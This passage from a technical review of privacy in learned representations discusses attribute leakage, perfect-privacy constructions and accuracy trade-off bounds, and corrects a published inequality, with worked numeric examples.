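Stadler and colleagues then used an adversary to train each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This reduced that attribute's leakage, but the gain for another attribute still exceeded the utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect and also found it in a deeper image network and in a model trained on Texas hospital records. In census data, an income predictor trained with Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method still leaked more about two of four attributes than it gained on income.

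The experiments partly address the complaint that the attributes are contrived, because people do worry about revealing whiteness and gender. But the comparison between gain and utility depends on how common each attribute is. If 90% of people have the same task label, even a perfect predictor has a utility of only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. An attacker's gain exceeds that if the success rate for guessing a balanced attribute rises from 50% to 56%.

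The networks also added no noise to their representations. The results show that ordinary training and censoring leave a good deal of excess information, as Song and Shmatikov had found with race, but not how much would remain if well-targeted noise were added.

A representation with γ = 0 would still reveal whatever the label reveals. In LFWA+, the labels "Attractive" and "Male" have a correlation of −0.31. If both attributes were balanced, this would let an attacker guess gender correctly about 65% of the time from the attractiveness score alone. Stadler and colleagues describe the gain in guessing gender from this correlation as small, but someone who agrees to an attractiveness score may not expect to reveal their gender at all.

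### Hiding one named attribute completely

A defender who has to hide only one known attribute, A, has more freedom, because Z can reveal everything else. The strictest aim is perfect privacy, I(A;Z) = 0, which constrains the total leakage rather than the excess.

Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, count everything in the input as useful and work out when a representation can carry information about the input while staying independent of the attribute A. This is possible exactly when the matrix of probabilities p(a|x), with one column for each input value x, has linearly dependent columns, which means that probability can be shifted between inputs without changing the distribution of A. The columns are always linearly dependent if the input has more possible values than the attribute.

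In their example, four inputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the private bit has its first value with probability 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% respectively. Over the whole population, that value has a probability of 46.25%. The best Z has three values, and the encoder produces each of them from a mixture of two inputs that keeps the probability at 46.25%. One value, for instance, comes from the first input 67.5% of the time and from the second 32.5% of the time:

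0.675·0.3 + 0.325·0.8 = 0.4625

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best mixtures. The resulting Z keeps 0.906 bits of the input's 1.75. Removing every trace of the attribute therefore loses 0.844 bits, more than six times the 0.13 bits that the attribute and the input share.

Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder prove in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* that when the private and useful data are dependent single bits, a representation Z that leaks nothing about the private bit has no utility. Rassouli and Gündüz prove the same for correlated Gaussian variables when the encoder sees only the useful variable. An encoder that also sees the private variable can use it to cancel the correlation.

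When there is a separate task label Y, a Z that is independent of A might carry information about the input but none about Y. For Z to be informative about Y, the shift in probability must change the distribution of Y while leaving the distribution of A unchanged. In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) also require the shift to be a combination of the rows of the matrix p(y|x). They present this stronger condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is only sufficient.

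Their own test distribution is a counterexample. It has four equally likely inputs in two pairs, and the private variable depends only on the pair. One of the two labels has probability 40% and 20% for the inputs in one pair, and 30% and 10% in the other. No shift meets the printed condition, but an encoder can still release whether the input is the first or second member of its pair. This reveals nothing about the private variable and keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits of information the input gives about the label.

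As in the earlier xor example, a representation can have zero total leakage and still have excess leakage. In the running example, A and Y agree 75% of the time. Suppose the encoder releases Y whenever they disagree, and when they agree, it releases Y two thirds of the time and the opposite value the other third. This Z is independent of A and matches the label 75% of the time. Z differs from Y only when A and Y agree, so an attacker who has the label knows A for certain for a quarter of the population, and the excess leakage is 0.12 bits.

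These constructions also require the exact probabilities p(a|x). A designer can write them down for a toy distribution with four inputs, but for photographs a model has to estimate them, and any error can cause a leak.

### The cost in accuracy

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, bound how much accuracy a defender must give up to hide a binary attribute. They define the attacker's advantage v as the largest difference, over all attackers, between how often an attacker guesses "1" for people with A = 1 and for people with A = 0. For a balanced attribute, an advantage of 0.5 means that the attacker is right 75% of the time. If e₀ and e₁ are the task classifier's error rates in the two groups, then

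e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½·(√J − √v)² whenever v ≤ J

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label's distributions in the two groups, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1 when using base-2 logarithms. In the running example, the label is 1 for 75% of one group and 25% of the other, so J is 0.189. If the attacker has no advantage, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.094, an average of at least 4.7%.

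A simpler argument gives a stronger result. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups in how common label 1 is, here 0.5. The classifier's predictions are computable from Z, so the rate at which it predicts label 1 can differ between the groups by at most v. Within each group, the predicted rate can differ from the true rate by at most the error rate. Therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ − v

This bound is never weaker than the one with J. When the attacker has no advantage, the average error must be at least 25%, and the Z constructed above has exactly that error, since it matches the label 75% of the time. In this example, each percentage point the defender removes from the attacker's accuracy also lowers accuracy on the task by one percentage point.

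Both bounds fall to zero if the label is equally common in the two groups, so they don't rule out a representation that hides an attribute unrelated to the task. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their bounds don't depend on the sizes of the groups. By contrast, I(A;Y) is close to zero when one group is rare, even if the label is much more common in that group.

They tested nine training methods on census records and on more than 20,000 face photographs, and none had both the best protection and the best accuracy. Adversarial training balanced the two best. For the methods that learn a representation, their charts also include a formal guarantee on the attacker's error. They calculated it by substituting an adversary's cross-entropy for H(A|Z), so a weak adversary can make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

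### An inequality that can't show a trade-off

Wu and colleagues, who built the depression-screening system InfoShield, also state a trade-off for named private information. With A for the information to hide, which in their system is the transcript, their inequality is

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;A|Y) − I(A;Z)

The condition is that Z is related to the pair (Y, A) only through the input X. Suppose that X, Y, A and Z are all the same fair bit. The condition holds because X determines the other three. The left side of the inequality is then 1 bit, but the right side is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the inequality is false.

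The missing term is I(Y;A), the information that the label and the private variable share. To derive the correct version, start from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Y;Z) + I(A;Z) = I(Y,A;Z) + I(Y;A) − I(Y;A|Z)

By data processing, I(Y,A;Z) is at most I(X;Y,A), which equals I(X;Y) + I(X;A|Y). Dropping the last term, which can only reduce the right side, gives

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;A|Y) + I(Y;A) − I(A;Z)

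For the four identical bits, both sides now equal 1. Wu and colleagues' original version holds if the label and the private variable are independent, because the missing term is then zero.

They interpret their inequality as evidence that reducing leakage limits the achievable utility. But the leakage term, I(A;Z), has a minus sign, so reducing it raises the upper bound on utility. The corrected version doesn't show a trade-off either. The sum I(X;A|Y) + I(Y;A) equals what X and Y together reveal about A, which is at least as much as Z reveals. The right side is therefore at least I(X;Y), and the data processing inequality already bounds I(Y;Z) by I(X;Y).

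The floor on total leakage derived earlier does express a trade-off. Rearranged, it gives

H(Y|Z) ≥ I(A;Y) − I(A;Z)

If the defender reduces the leakage below what the label reveals about A, the remaining uncertainty about the label must be at least as large as the shortfall. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the strongest privacy setting reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender to 48.3% and the depression score from 0.784 to 0.721. The drop in the depression score is consistent with a trade-off, but it is smaller than the score's spread of 0.097 across data splits.
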